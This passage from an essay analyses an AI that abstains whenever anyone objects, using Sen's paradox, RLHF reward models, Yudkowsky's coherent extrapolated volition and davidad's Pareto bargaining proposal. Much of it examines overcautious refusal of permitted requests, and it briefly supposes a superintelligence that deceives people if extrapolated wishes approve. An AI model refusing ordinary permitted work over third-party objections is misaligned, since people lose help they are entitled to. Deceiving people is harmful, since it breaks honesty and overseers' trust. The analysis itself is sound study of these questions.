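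The economic defence applies Wicksell's argument to land. Neighbours with some power to refuse can bargain for compensation. If a developer needs their consent to build a block of flats, he has to offer them enough to agree or drop the plan, rather than leave them to bear the lost light and quiet. The North Carolina survey found that something like this happens in practice, as a petition, or the threat of one, can get the two sides to negotiate and revise the project.

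The people who would live in the flats take no part in the negotiation between the developer and the neighbours. Only landowners can sign a protest petition, which also leaves out tenants next door who would have to live with the noise. If the developer and the neighbours settle on 20 flats instead of 30, both may be content, but ten households have to look elsewhere. Requiring those households' consent as well would not get the other ten flats built, because a veto can only keep things as they are, and they want a change.

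## An AI that does nothing when anyone objects

Almost everything people ask an AI assistant to do changes the status quo, so an AI that needed everyone's consent would face vetoes far more often than a builder does.

This case and its numbers are invented. Ana and Ben share a flat. Ana wants to dye her hair green, Ben wants a tattoo on his neck, and each asks the same AI to book the appointment. Each dislikes the other's plan. Suppose for now that the salon and the tattoo studio take bookings only through this AI, so neither Ana nor Ben can go ahead without it.

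The AI can help neither of them, Ana only, Ben only, or both. Sen's book example had only three outcomes because, as *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out, at most one of the two men could read the book. Ana's choice about her hair and Ben's choice about his neck don't restrict each other, which is how liberals usually picture private choices.

### Green hair and a tattoo

In the first version of the case, getting your own choice is worth 1 and the other person's choice costs you 2.

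| The AI helps | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Ana only | 1 | −2 |
| Ben only | −2 | 1 |
| Both | −1 | −1 |

The claim about abstaining AIs is right in the case where Ben objects to Ana's green hair, Ana objects to Ben's tattoo, and the AI books nothing. This outcome is Pareto-efficient, because helping one of them would make the other worse off by 2, and helping both would make each worse off by 1. It also breaches liberty, since a liberal would let Ana decide about her hair and Ben about his neck.

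If they could decide for themselves, both would go ahead, because Ana gains 1 from green hair and Ben gains 1 from his tattoo, whatever the other does. Each would end up at −1, in the only one of the four outcomes that is not efficient. Fairly ordinary preferences thus produce the conflict in Sen's theorem.

Ana and Ben would therefore both prefer the abstaining AI to one that helps everybody who asks. That counts in its favour, but they could get the same result without it by agreeing that she will keep her hair brown if he keeps his neck bare. Either could drop that agreement later. The abstaining AI holds them to the same terms, although they never agreed to them, and releases them only if both consent.

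The veto doesn't fully explain why the AI does nothing. An AI that gave nobody a veto and added up the numbers would also do nothing, because it would get 0 for helping neither, −1 for helping one and −2 for helping both.

### One request at a time, or both together

In the second version, your own choice is worth 2 and the other person's costs you 1.

| The AI helps | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
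| Ana only | 2 | −1 |
| Ben only | −1 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the AI takes requests one at a time. When Ana asks, Ben stands to lose 1 and objects. When Ben asks, Ana objects for the same reason. They stay at 0, although both would prefer the AI to help them both. By doing nothing, the AI now violates the Pareto criterion as well as liberty.

Ben can foresee that if he lets Ana's request through, she will veto his tattoo. Once her hair is green, the status quo is worth 2 to her, and his tattoo would bring her down to 1. He could safely let her request through only if she promised not to object to the tattoo and the AI held her to the promise.

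The AI can avoid the problem by putting both bookings to both people as a single proposal. Each of them gains 1, so both accept, and both get their private choices. The AI has to ask whether they prefer the package to no bookings, because the package is neither person's first choice. Ana, for example, would most like green hair and no tattoo in the flat.

In the first version, the package doesn't increase liberty, because it would take Ana and Ben each from 0 to −1 and both refuse it. Paying for consent doesn't help either. If the numbers are sums of money, Ana would pay at most 1 for green hair, and Ben would want at least 2 to put up with it.

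With two people like these, the package passes if each values their own choice at least as much as they mind the other's. This becomes harder to satisfy as the group grows. If your own choice is worth b and each other person's choice costs you c, a package of n people's requests leaves you with

b − (n − 1)c

For ten people with the numbers from the second version, each person's total is 2 − 9 = −7, so everyone refuses. They would accept only if each person minded every other person's choice by at most 2/9, about 0.22. Even in a group of three, a flatmate who asks for nothing and dislikes tattoos would veto the package unless it included a payment to him. Finding an acceptable package can also take a lot of searching, because twenty requests can be combined into more than a million packages.

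### The chance that nobody objects

Ben is the only person who has had a say about Ana's hair so far. If everyone who minds counts as affected, she also needs the consent of her colleagues, her neighbours and anyone who might see a photograph. As with the owner's 49 neighbours, if each of n other people objects independently with probability p, the chance that nobody objects is

(1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that each person objects | Number of other people | Chance that nobody objects |
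|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.005% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 8 billion | Effectively zero |

The last figure is a decimal point followed by more than 3,400 zeros. For Ana to have an even chance when the whole world has a veto, each person's probability of objecting would have to be about 1 in 11.5 billion. The same thing happens when people only compare two answers from a chatbot. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) remark in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that agreement becomes increasingly unlikely with many raters.

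People don't object independently, though, because some requests are more contentious than others. Suppose nobody objects to nine requests in ten, and each person has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to the tenth. The average rate of objection is still 1 in 1,000, but a random request now gets past 1,000 people about 90 per cent of the time instead of 37, because the objections are concentrated on a few requests. Objections could also be spread more evenly than the formula assumes. If exactly one person in every thousand objected to each request, no request would get through.

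Bunching makes the rule workable in a town but probably not in the world. The 90 per cent figure depends on some requests bothering nobody. If each person had even a one-in-a-billion chance of minding an uncontroversial request, the chance that none of 8 billion people would object to it would be about 0.03 per cent.

The formula also assumes that objections to different requests are independent, so it leaves out the person who objects to everything, perhaps because he opposes AI or enjoys the power. An AI that served the whole world and abstained whenever anyone affected objected would do nothing for anybody as long as one such person was alive and counted as affected.

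Some evidence on how often people agree comes from small groups. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible chatbot answers to each of a series of prompts about contested values. About 17 people judged each prompt. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies which options deserve society's consent, using 319 cases from this dataset, in which raters could also flag answers as unacceptable. In 175 of them (55 per cent), at least one answer had everyone's approval.

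That is a lot of agreement for prompts chosen to be contentious, but flagging was optional, so a rater who skipped it probably counted as approving. A case also needed only one acceptable answer out of four. If each rater had an independent 10 per cent chance of rejecting any given answer, at least one of the four answers would be approved by all 17 raters about 52 per cent of the time, which is close to the actual figure. With 1,000 raters and the same rejection rate, the chance would be almost zero.

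### Old habits and new requests

If Ana's hair was already green when the abstaining AI arrived, her veto would protect it, as the owner's veto protected the pink wall, but one person's objection could still stop her from dyeing it blue.

The rule therefore treats a new practice worse than an old one that people dislike just as much. Suppose one person in a town hates the smell of coffee, and another hates the smell of a new herbal drink. Coffee drinkers would veto any proposal to get rid of coffee. Nobody drinks the herbal drink yet, so one objection keeps it out, and it never gains drinkers who could veto a ban.

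An existing practice is safe from a veto only if it can continue without the AI. Ana's green hair grows out, so she needs an appointment every six weeks. If the AI books her appointments, each booking is a new request that Ben can veto, much as Carla could refuse to renew the tax for the street lamp. People who rely on an abstaining AI for repeat prescriptions or grocery orders would let others veto things they already do routinely. The AI's designers could prevent this by defining the status quo as continuing existing tasks, but then Ana could veto any attempt to stop the appointments.

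Packages can also undo private choices. In the first version, suppose Ana already has green hair and Ben a tattoo, so each is at −1. Ben can't get the AI to reverse only her hair colour, because she would fall to −2 and object. But both would accept a package that reversed both choices, since each would rise to 0. The package would then bind Ana as the exchange bound Prude, because she could not dye her hair green again without Ben's consent.

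### Declining to help and controlling access

So far we have assumed that bookings go through the AI. Suppose instead that Ana can call the salon and Ben can call the studio, and that the nuisance of calling lowers each person's utility by 0.3. The AI can then no longer keep anyone's hair brown just by declining both requests.

With the numbers from the first version, each of them now goes ahead alone and ends up with 1 − 0.3 − 2 = −1.3. If the AI had helped both, each would have ended up with −1. Its refusal therefore leaves both worse off without preventing either private choice. So the AI violates the Pareto criterion but not their liberty, which is the opposite of the claim.

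Ben's objection is also unclear. Ana's hair will be green whether or not the AI books the appointment, so the booking makes no difference to him. If the AI asks whether he minds its help, he will say no if he is honest, unless he dislikes the AI's involvement in itself. If it asks whether he minds green hair, he will say yes, and the AI will refuse for no good reason. Under a consent rule, the AI should ask about the difference its action would make.

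Most cases fall in between. If there is a 60 per cent chance that Ana would go ahead without help, the AI's help raises the chance of green hair by 40 percentage points and leaves Ben 0.8 worse off on average. He has an honest objection, and the liberal has a complaint if the AI acts on it. The objection and the complaint both grow stronger the more power the AI has to stop Ana. If it can't stop her, its refusal does nothing for Ben and only inconveniences Ana.

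How much control the AI has also depends on who is asking. The phone call is a burden of 0.3 for Ana, but for someone who can't use a telephone, arranging the appointment without help might be a greater burden than the appointment is worth. By refusing, the AI would control that person's access to the choice, whereas it would only be declining to help Ana.

A hairdresser who won't dye hair green doesn't breach Ana's liberty when there are other hairdressers in town. Something similar would be true of AI systems if they followed different rules. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue for many AI systems, each following norms that its stakeholders have agreed on, instead of a single powerful system that serves everybody's combined preferences. Ana could then try another assistant, though this would help her only if some assistants didn't abstain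 whenever Ben objected. Under this proposal, people would also consent to a system's norms rather than to each request, as Buchanan applied consent to the constitution rather than to ordinary laws.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, includes a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. Claude can always comply with all of them by refusing, because they restrict only what it does and don't oblige it to prevent anything. Doing nothing never breaks a consent rule either. But Anthropic also says that Claude should never see an unhelpful response as "an automatically safe choice", because refusals have downsides too, including for people who need access to important resources.

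The document is close to the liberal view of Ana's hair. It tells Claude to respect people's right to make choices "within their own purview", even at some risk to themselves, and to consider how much difference its help would make, for example when the information is freely available anyway. Claude should also say openly when it isn't helping, rather than quietly do a worse job. This matters for Ana because she will call the salon only if she knows that she has no appointment.

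Claude is supposed to weigh other people's interests without giving each person a veto. It imagines 1,000 people sending the same message and chooses the best response to all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one person in a million would misuse its help, while others are fine even if most of the people asking mean harm, because they could do so little. A consent rule can't make this distinction, because a single objection blocks an action however little harm it could do.

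Anthropic does want refusals to stop illegitimate attempts to seize power. Past attempts needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and Anthropic wants Claude to be one of the "many hands" that can refuse. This works only if enough others refuse too. Refusals could likewise stop Ana from dyeing her hair if every assistant and salon deferred to Ben.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes among its general principles maximising users' autonomy "to the extent it is safe and feasible." This leaves room to refuse dangerous requests, but helping someone dye their hair green isn't dangerous just because a flatmate dislikes the colour.

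### When the system has to answer

An AI can leave a tattoo unbooked, but when somebody asks it a question it has to give some reply, even if that reply is a refusal. Its developers therefore need a way to rank replies. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, and the developers train a reward model to give higher scores to the replies that people preferred. They then train the AI to produce replies that score well. None of the possible replies counts as the status quo, so Sen's theorem applies to the ranking itself.

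Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, illustrates this with two raters and three replies about a political party. Reply 1 calls the party fascist, reply 2 denies it, and reply 3 says its agenda is too complicated for either label. Rater A strongly opposes the party but would rather stay neutral than reveal a political bias, so A ranks the replies 3, 1, 2. Rater B is happy to defend the party and ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra gives B the right to decide between replies 2 and 3, and gives one rater the right to decide between 1 and 3. The paper names B for that pair too, but the reasoning there is about A's wish to stay neutral. Mishra concludes that these rights are inconsistent with the Pareto principle.

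They are not, on these rankings. A's right puts 3 above 1, B's right puts 2 above 3, and the only thing the raters agree on is that 3 is better than 1. Reply 2 comes out on top without any conflict. To get Sen's cycle, B's ranking has to change:

| | Rater A | Rater B | Both prefer | Social ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra's rankings | 3, 1, 2 | 2, 3, 1 | 3 to 1 | 2, then 3, then 1 |
| Rankings that give a cycle | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 to 2 | 3 above 1, 1 above 2, 2 above 3 |

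The second row has the same structure as Sen's book example, but it makes little sense as a description of raters. B would have to prefer the reply that calls the party fascist to every other reply, while insisting on the right to have the AI deny it. Lewd enjoyed the idea of Prude reading the book, but it is hard to think of a similar reason for B.

It is also hard to see why either rater should have a right over the reply. If every user gets the same answer about the party, the answer is nobody's private choice. Rights make more sense when different users can get different replies. Mishra mentions a user in a classroom who would rather not see language they consider racist. In that case an outcome specifies what each user sees, and a rater with views about what other people should read can take the role of Prude.

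The theorem does apply to RLHF in general. Mishra concludes from it that aligning AI with everyone's values will always violate somebody's private preferences. That is too strong, because Sen proved only that every method fails for some combination of rankings. In the second version of Ana and Ben's case, their rights lead to the AI helping both, which both prefer to getting no help. As a remedy, Mishra suggests a family of models that each serve a particular group. This would reduce conflicts by letting people get different replies.

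### Objections without vetoes

RLHF in practice gives no single rater a veto, but it can work in favour of people who object strongly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard way of training a reward model, under idealised conditions, ranks replies by their Borda scores. A reply's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. With three replies, this amounts to giving each reply 2 points for every first place and 1 point for every second place.

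Suppose 55 of 100 raters rank a bold reply first, a bland one second and a rude one last, while the other 45 rank bland first, rude second and bold last. With two points for first place and one for second, the bold reply gets 110 points, the bland one 145 and the rude one 45. Bland wins, although a majority prefers bold, because so many raters put bold last. If only one rater had objected to the bold reply this way, it would have won 198 to 101.

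Developers can remove even this protection before training starts. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers keep only the majority's choice in each comparison and discard the other votes as noise. The bold reply then beats both of the other replies, and the 45 raters who ranked it last have no effect.

A system without a veto can still violate the Pareto criterion. Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that a simple reward model, trained as well as possible, can score one reply above another that everybody prefers. Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, so a reply that is both less helpful and more toxic can win. They prove that the problem can persist with more flexible reward models, including some small neural networks. They explain that a reward model has something like a limited capacity, which it uses on comparisons that are common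 in the data or involve large differences. It may therefore get a small difference wrong even though nobody disputes it.

The abstaining AI in Ana and Ben's second version missed an outcome that both preferred because it considered each request separately, whereas the reward model picks the worse reply because of how it fits its data. Hollender and Kraiczy show that better data can fix this problem in the simplest reward models, at least in an idealised setting where the comparisons cover every kind of difference evenly.

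Other researchers give people some power to block, but less than a full veto. In the framework of Dong and colleagues, each person ranks the options and also approves or disapproves of each one. A threshold rule permits an option if a fixed share of people approve it, and the consent rule is the strictest of these, with a threshold of 100 per cent. At that threshold, often no option is permitted, and an abstaining AI would do nothing.

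The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1981 that if some option must always survive, a group can block no more than a share of the options proportional to its size. Suppose four people are choosing among five replies. If each can block one, at least one reply is left, but if each can block two, their eight blocks could cover all five. The *proportional veto core* is the set of options that remain when every group uses its share.

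*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to choose statements that express common ground in a divided population. An AI can write a practically endless number of such statements, so the method samples statements and people instead of asking everyone about every statement. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies a related test while an AI composes the statement. It looks for a lottery over statements such that no group, given influence in proportion to its size, could switch to another lottery that all its members prefer.

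A proportional veto can let through options that few people approve. Dong and colleagues adapted it so that people can't help block an option they approve, and tried it on the 319 chatbot cases. In 52 of them, it permitted an answer that fewer than half of the raters approved. A simple majority threshold, by contrast, permitted an answer in 50 cases that a minority could have blocked with less than its proportional share of veto power.

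Their compromise compares the number of people trying to block an option with the number who approve it. In a group of 100, a minority of s people is guaranteed the power to block a share s/(100 − s) of the options. That share is about 1 per cent for one person, 11 per cent for ten, and 67 per cent for forty. No option survives unless at least half the group approves it. They also suggest a gentler use of unanimity, in which society accepts only unanimously approved options if there are any, and otherwise uses a weaker rule.

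*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) limits harm instead of counting objectors. Its methods maximise total welfare subject to conditions such as a ceiling on how much any individual or group may lose. Suppose only Ana has a request, and her having green hair would raise her welfare by 2 and lower Ben's by 1. If nobody may lose more than 1, the AI would book her appointment. If the ceiling were zero, Ben would have a veto again.

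These rules would protect Ana from a lone objector, but most would not if many people objected. Suppose 60 people out of 100 find green hair unacceptable and want it brown, while the other 40 are on her side. The majority threshold, the proportional veto and the compromise that Dong and colleagues propose would all rule out green. The welfare rule's outcome would depend on how much the 60 minded and where its designers set the ceiling. None of these rules gives Ana's preference about her own hair more weight than a stranger's.

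## Coherent extrapolated volition: a higher bar for yes than for no

Ben might object to Ana's green hair because he wrongly thinks the dye is poisonous, or because he is still angry with her about the rent. An AI that obeys every stated objection would refuse to book her hair appointment in either case. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) instead act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, where those wishes agree.

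In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and decides to ask for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His *volition* is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating a volition can go much further than correcting a mistaken belief. The AI would also work out what Fred would want if he were more like the person he wishes he were and had grown up further in the company of everyone else. It would do this for all of humanity and look for agreement.

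Some extrapolated wishes are more reliable than others. A wish has *spread* if the AI can't predict it, and *muddle* if it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana but complain if he didn't get one. Its *distance* is roughly how hard it would be to explain to the person as he is today.

### Yes, no and doing nothing

Wishes cohere more when more people share them, hold them more strongly, or have more settled reasons for them, and less when more people actively disagree. Yudkowsky wanted coherence to be easier to counter than to create, so the AI should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'"

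The AI needs less agreement to prevent a narrow range of outcomes than to steer humanity into one. Preventing a particular plague leaves nearly every other future possible, whereas making everyone live in one particular kind of city rules out nearly all other futures.

In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

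This "no" is more powerful than a veto under a consent rule. If an AI abstains, the owner may still be free to paint her wall pink herself, but a superintelligence that set out to prevent pink walls could stop her.

If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI must leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. Yudkowsky says that if humanity's volition as a whole is this chaotic, the attempt "must fail visibly and safely." The proposal comes closest to an abstaining AI in this case, because nothing happens without enough agreement.

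Shutting down returns people to the status quo, which Yudkowsky thought was terrible. He expected careless developers to destroy humanity eventually, for example with an AI that tries to make people smile and covers the solar system in tiny smiley faces. Rae's point that inaction is also a choice is especially strong if inaction leads to extinction.

### A firm 10 per cent

Nobody has a veto merely by objecting. Yudkowsky says that a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might be countered by a strong, unmuddled preference of 10 per cent. He gives no formula, but invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose each person's wish counts for its strength multiplied by its clarity:

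| Group | People | Strength | Clarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muddled majority | 60 | 2 | 0.3 | 36 |
| Firm minority | 10 | 5 | 0.9 | 45 |

The minority outweighs the majority. A single person with the same clarity would need a wish of strength 40 to match the majority, eight times as strong as any minority member's wish. Whether a fanatic could have such a wish depends on whether the formula limits strength, which Yudkowsky doesn't specify.

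Under the proposal, people also don't actually give their consent. This prevents holdouts, because a neighbour who secretly likes pink can't gain by pretending to hate it if the AI can read his real preference. But Yudkowsky's AI would be the kind of outside expert that Buchanan distrusted.

Yudkowsky largely agrees with Buchanan about dealings between humans. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. He thinks a superintelligence needs different precautions, because if Fred refuses to hear why his wish is dangerous, granting it could be little better than murder. Under those precautions, a person's actual refusal is no longer decisive, even about her own wall.

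### The rules Yudkowsky withdrew

Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky took the coherence rules out of the initial design. He explained that he had been confusing the design of a good permanent arrangement, which he called a "Nice Place to Live", with the design of an *initial dynamic*, a first procedure for asking humanity what arrangement it wants. He assigned the coherence rules to the permanent arrangement. The initial dynamic could include them only if they didn't make it too hard to change, or "require unrealistic unanimity to leap to better meta-rules".

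Yudkowsky worried that any rule demanding wide agreement would favor the status quo. The programmers' first design would be the status quo, and their mistakes would remain unless nearly everyone agreed on how to correct them. A requirement to compromise is especially hard to remove if people have to compromise on removing it. He therefore suggested that a sufficiently strong win might be allowed to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely.

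This reverses Buchanan and Tullock's arrangement, which required unanimity for the constitution but not for decisions made under it. Yudkowsky would require compromise when people write ordinary rules, but not when they write the rules for making rules. Unanimity protects anyone who dissents from the constitution. Yudkowsky's arrangement instead protects everyone from a flawed first version, but it also gives a large majority more power. Yudkowsky acknowledged that if 80 per cent of humanity formed one coherent group, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent.

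Yudkowsky considered and rejected starting with a system that gave each individual their own extrapolated wish. He argued that a collective procedure could later hand decisions over to individuals, but a system of separate individuals could not redesign itself collectively. It would also have to follow the wishes of a six-month-old baby, which might not include growing into a human adult. Yudkowsky had once been a libertarian who would rule out even the smallest "nonconsensual touch", but he was no longer sure. He guessed that 95 per cent of people, once extrapolated, might accept that people can sometimes affect one another without consent.

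### A pink wall that most people mind

Yudkowsky doesn't work through an example of a private choice that many other people mind, so we have to infer how his coherence rules would treat one. Suppose humanity adopts those rules after all, and most people would still dislike pink walls no matter how much they knew.

If paint comes in 20 colours, banning pink leaves 19 and requiring white leaves one. The ban therefore looks like a narrow restriction, which needs less agreement. Suppose a ban needs 70 per cent support and a requirement needs 95 per cent. If 80 per cent of people want all walls white, they can't make an owner paint her walls white, but they can stop her from painting them pink.

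They could also ban the other 18 colours one at a time, with the same 80 per cent support, until only white was left. To prevent this, the AI would have to judge the bans together. And if the shop sells only pink and white, banning pink is the same as requiring white, and the rules don't specify which threshold applies.

The owner does much better if opinion is divided, because the AI needs no agreement to leave her alone. Arbital's later encyclopedia article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes people who agree that they don't want an AI to destroy them but disagree about pizza toppings. In its example, the AI should protect them and not interfere with the toppings. A page on the forum LessWrong similarly quotes Yudkowsky as saying that where extrapolation leads to several different outcomes, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not choose among them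 itself.

Comparing this with an abstaining AI, which the owner has asked to paint her white wall pink, gives roughly the following results:

| Who would still object after extrapolation | Abstaining AI | AI following the coherence rules |
|---|---|---|
| One neighbour | Refuses to paint | Leaves the owner free to paint |
| Half of humanity, mildly | Refuses to paint | Probably leaves her free to paint |
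| Nearly everyone, strongly | Refuses to paint | May stop her from painting |

The coherence rules protect her from a lone busybody, which the consent rule doesn't. They are more dangerous to her when nearly everyone has the same nosy preference. They also leave her free to paint only if she can do it without the AI. If she needs its help, the higher bar for "yes" could leave her with a white wall.

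The outcome depends heavily on how the AI frames the question. If it asks about this one wall, the owner's wish competes with everybody else's. If it asks whether people should control the colour of one another's walls, anyone with an unpopular taste has a reason to take her side, and those people could well include the firm 10 per cent she needs.

### Would the objections survive?

Many nosy preferences might not survive extrapolation. Arbital describes someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes they want this out of kindness. If they could see a printout of their emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change their mind. In a more violent example from Yudkowsky, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. Fred actually hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, so Yudkowsky would leave the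 killing out of Fred's volition.

In both examples, the person already disapproves of the real motive. But a neighbour who just finds pink ugly may know that this is their motive and see nothing wrong with it. Prude might drop his objection to *Lady Chatterley's Lover* if it rested on a false belief about how the book affects readers, but he might keep it if he thought the book indecent.

Yudkowsky also expected hostile wishes to cancel out. He wrote that Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis have opposing wishes, whereas Gandhi's and Martin Luther King's wishes add up because both men loved everyone. But hostility cancels out only when people direct it at each other, so if 49 neighbours all dislike the same pink wall, their wishes add up too.

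An online essay titled *CEV* doubts that extrapolation would bring people together. It argues that people's ideas of who they wish they were diverge widely, so "the more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes." That would be a serious problem for an AI meant to rescue humanity, but it might protect the owner of the wall, since the AI couldn't ban pink walls if people disagreed about them.

Another reply is that such an AI shouldn't be concerned with walls. Yudkowsky thought it should choose a small set of universal background rules, something like laws of nature, and not "optimize every detail of individual lives." One current rule is that people age, grow weaker and die, and he would like to change that one. He thought people should be able to learn and understand all the rules in a reasonable time. He also guessed that humanity would want only emergency first aid from the AI and would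 prefer to decide its own future.

This would suit a liberal well, but it is a prediction about what people would choose. Yudkowsky left both the coherence rules and the preference for a few background rules out of the initial dynamic. When a questioner objected that a majority could then coerce individuals, he agreed that it could. He expected humanity to add a bill of rights later but refused to write one in himself, saying that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

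### What later versions keep and change

The Arbital article keeps the idea that the AI should act only where people's wishes cohere, but it also gives weight to minorities with strong preferences. For example, a small group firmly opposed to cruelty to animals should be able to prevent it, because most people would gain little from hurting animals. The article borrows a "parliamentary model" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which people can use their limited influence on the issues they care about most. In 2023, Yudkowsky added a warning about the power that one version of this model would give to malicious people.

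The article is clearer than the 2004 paper that disagreement doesn't justify doing nothing. If two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind, you should look for one they both like. If there isn't one, you should find a kind that one of them likes and the other is indifferent to, and toss a coin to decide who gets their way. An abstaining AI might bring nothing if each person vetoed the other's favourite. The coin toss makes sense for juice because the two have to share it. With pizza, each person can have their own topping, so no toss is needed unless one of them minds what the other is eating.

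A commenter on the article points out that people often do mind. Greater wealth may settle conflicts between people who only want happy, normal lives, but many people also have preferences about what happens in the rest of the world. The commenter thinks these preferences almost necessarily conflict, because satisfying any of them uses up resources.

Arbital also says that nobody should attempt coherent extrapolated volition with their first advanced AI, because it is too complicated to get right. It says developers should start with an AI that carries out limited tasks, and could agree in advance to use coherent extrapolated volition for a later one.

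The later version also includes more ways to stop the project. In 2004 Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Arbital suggests a vote by the extrapolated volitions of the people who contributed to the project. If they reject the outcome, the AI extrapolates humanity again, leaving out the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else's wishes or welfare if they had the power. If the contributors reject that outcome too, the AI shuts down. The AI would disregard strategic votes, so contributors couldn't reject a tolerable outcome in the hope of getting a better one.

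The contributors' veto would give the owner of the wall little protection. She has no vote unless she contributed, and the contributors can only accept or reject the outcome as a whole. They are supposed to reject it only if it is too horrible to allow, and a ban on pink walls would not be nearly that bad.

Recent work moves further away from a single collective wish. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats Yudkowsky's proposal as a precursor to its own aim of AI that helps people flourish, but it envisages many actors pursuing different goals and doesn't assume that human flourishing has one coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026), a paper about aligning AI with people's aspirations, objects that Yudkowsky's proposal is "volitional all the way down", since what counts as correct is always what humanity would want. If extrapolated humanity approved of some well-meant deception, Yudkowsky's AI would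 deceive people.

*Position* would instead hold AI to a minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, regardless of what extrapolated humanity wanted. It chooses these requirements because almost any set of goals depends on them. They don't include the freedom to paint your own wall pink.

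## Davidad's Pareto proposal and Cederborg's two objectors

Under Yudkowsky's coherence rules, a large enough majority could override everybody else. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes online as davidad, proposed something closer to a guarantee that nobody would lose. His *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) describes thirteen problems and how he hopes to solve them. The thirteenth concerns *pivotal processes*, or plans for getting the world safely through the arrival of very powerful AI. Davidad thinks that anyone who proposes one has a duty to make it "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens." His practical reason is that engineers and governments need to feel good about a plan if they are going to work on it together without hiding their goals.

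He proposes keeping a superintelligence in a secure computing environment, where it would design limited plans for particular tasks, such as preventing a catastrophe or supplying clean water. People would check the specification, and software would check a proof that the plan met it. This would give humanity time to work on harder problems, including the one that coherent extrapolated volition is meant to solve.

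### Choosing a plan by lottery and bargaining

Davidad would let everyone with a stake in the plan submit their own model of the world and specification of what they want. The system would then search for a Nash bargaining solution "with respect to the random dictator policy."

A *random dictator* policy picks one person at random, with equal chances for all, and does what that person wants. It treats everyone alike, but everyone may prefer a compromise. Suppose Asha and Tom share a plot of land. Asha wants a garden and Tom wants a workshop, and each values their own choice at 10 and the other's at 0. Tossing a coin to decide is worth 5 to each on average. If a small garden beside a small workshop is worth 7 to each, both prefer that to the coin toss.

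*Nash bargaining*, named after the mathematician John Nash, picks the outcome with the largest product of gains. Each person's gain is the difference between the value of the outcome to them, uᵢ(x), and the value of what they would get if the talks failed, dᵢ:

(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂) × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ)

No person i may end up with less than dᵢ. If the talks fail, the coin toss decides, so d is 5 for both. The shared plot gives each of them 2 more than d and scores 2 × 2 = 4, while a plan worth 8 to Asha and 6 to Tom scores 3 × 1 = 3. Doubling all of Tom's numbers would double every product, and the same plan would still score highest, so nobody has to compare Tom's happiness with Asha's.

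### The world without superintelligence

The 2023 list doesn't limit what the random dictator may ask for. Thomas Cederborg, who studies proposed goals for powerful AI, objected that a few fanatics might want the AI to torture everyone they considered a heretic. Other people would then have to make terrible concessions in the bargaining to avoid the risk that a fanatic won the lottery.

In 2024 davidad clarified that the dictator would choose only among Pareto improvements, measured against a world with no superintelligence. Torturing heretics is not a Pareto improvement, because it leaves them worse off than they would be in that world.

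This deals with the torture, but it also turns the Pareto criterion into a consent rule, because the dictator may choose only plans that nobody likes less than a world without superintelligence. The Pareto ranking alone would not forbid a plan that helps billions of people and displeases one, but davidad's rule does. That one person has a veto, even if nobody asks for their consent. Since people submit their own specifications, a holdout could exaggerate their dislike to get better terms.

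The status quo in this rule is hypothetical. Blocking the plan may not prevent superintelligence, because somebody else might build a dangerous one first, which is another of the problems on davidad's list. So a person could veto a plan they would much prefer to what actually happens.

### Gregg and Jeff

Cederborg replied that with this baseline there may be no Pareto improvements at all. Two people are enough to rule them all out. Gregg and Jeff both believe that heretics deserve punishment, but they disagree about who the heretics are. Between them they count everybody, including each other. The argument then runs as follows:

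1. Suppose a plan improves somebody's life, for example by bringing clean water to a village.
2. Every villager is a heretic according to Gregg or Jeff.
3. Whichever of them regards a villager as a heretic thinks that improving the villager's life makes the world worse.
4. He therefore prefers the world without superintelligence, and the plan is not a Pareto improvement.
5. A plan that punishes the villagers instead is not a Pareto improvement either, because the villagers object.

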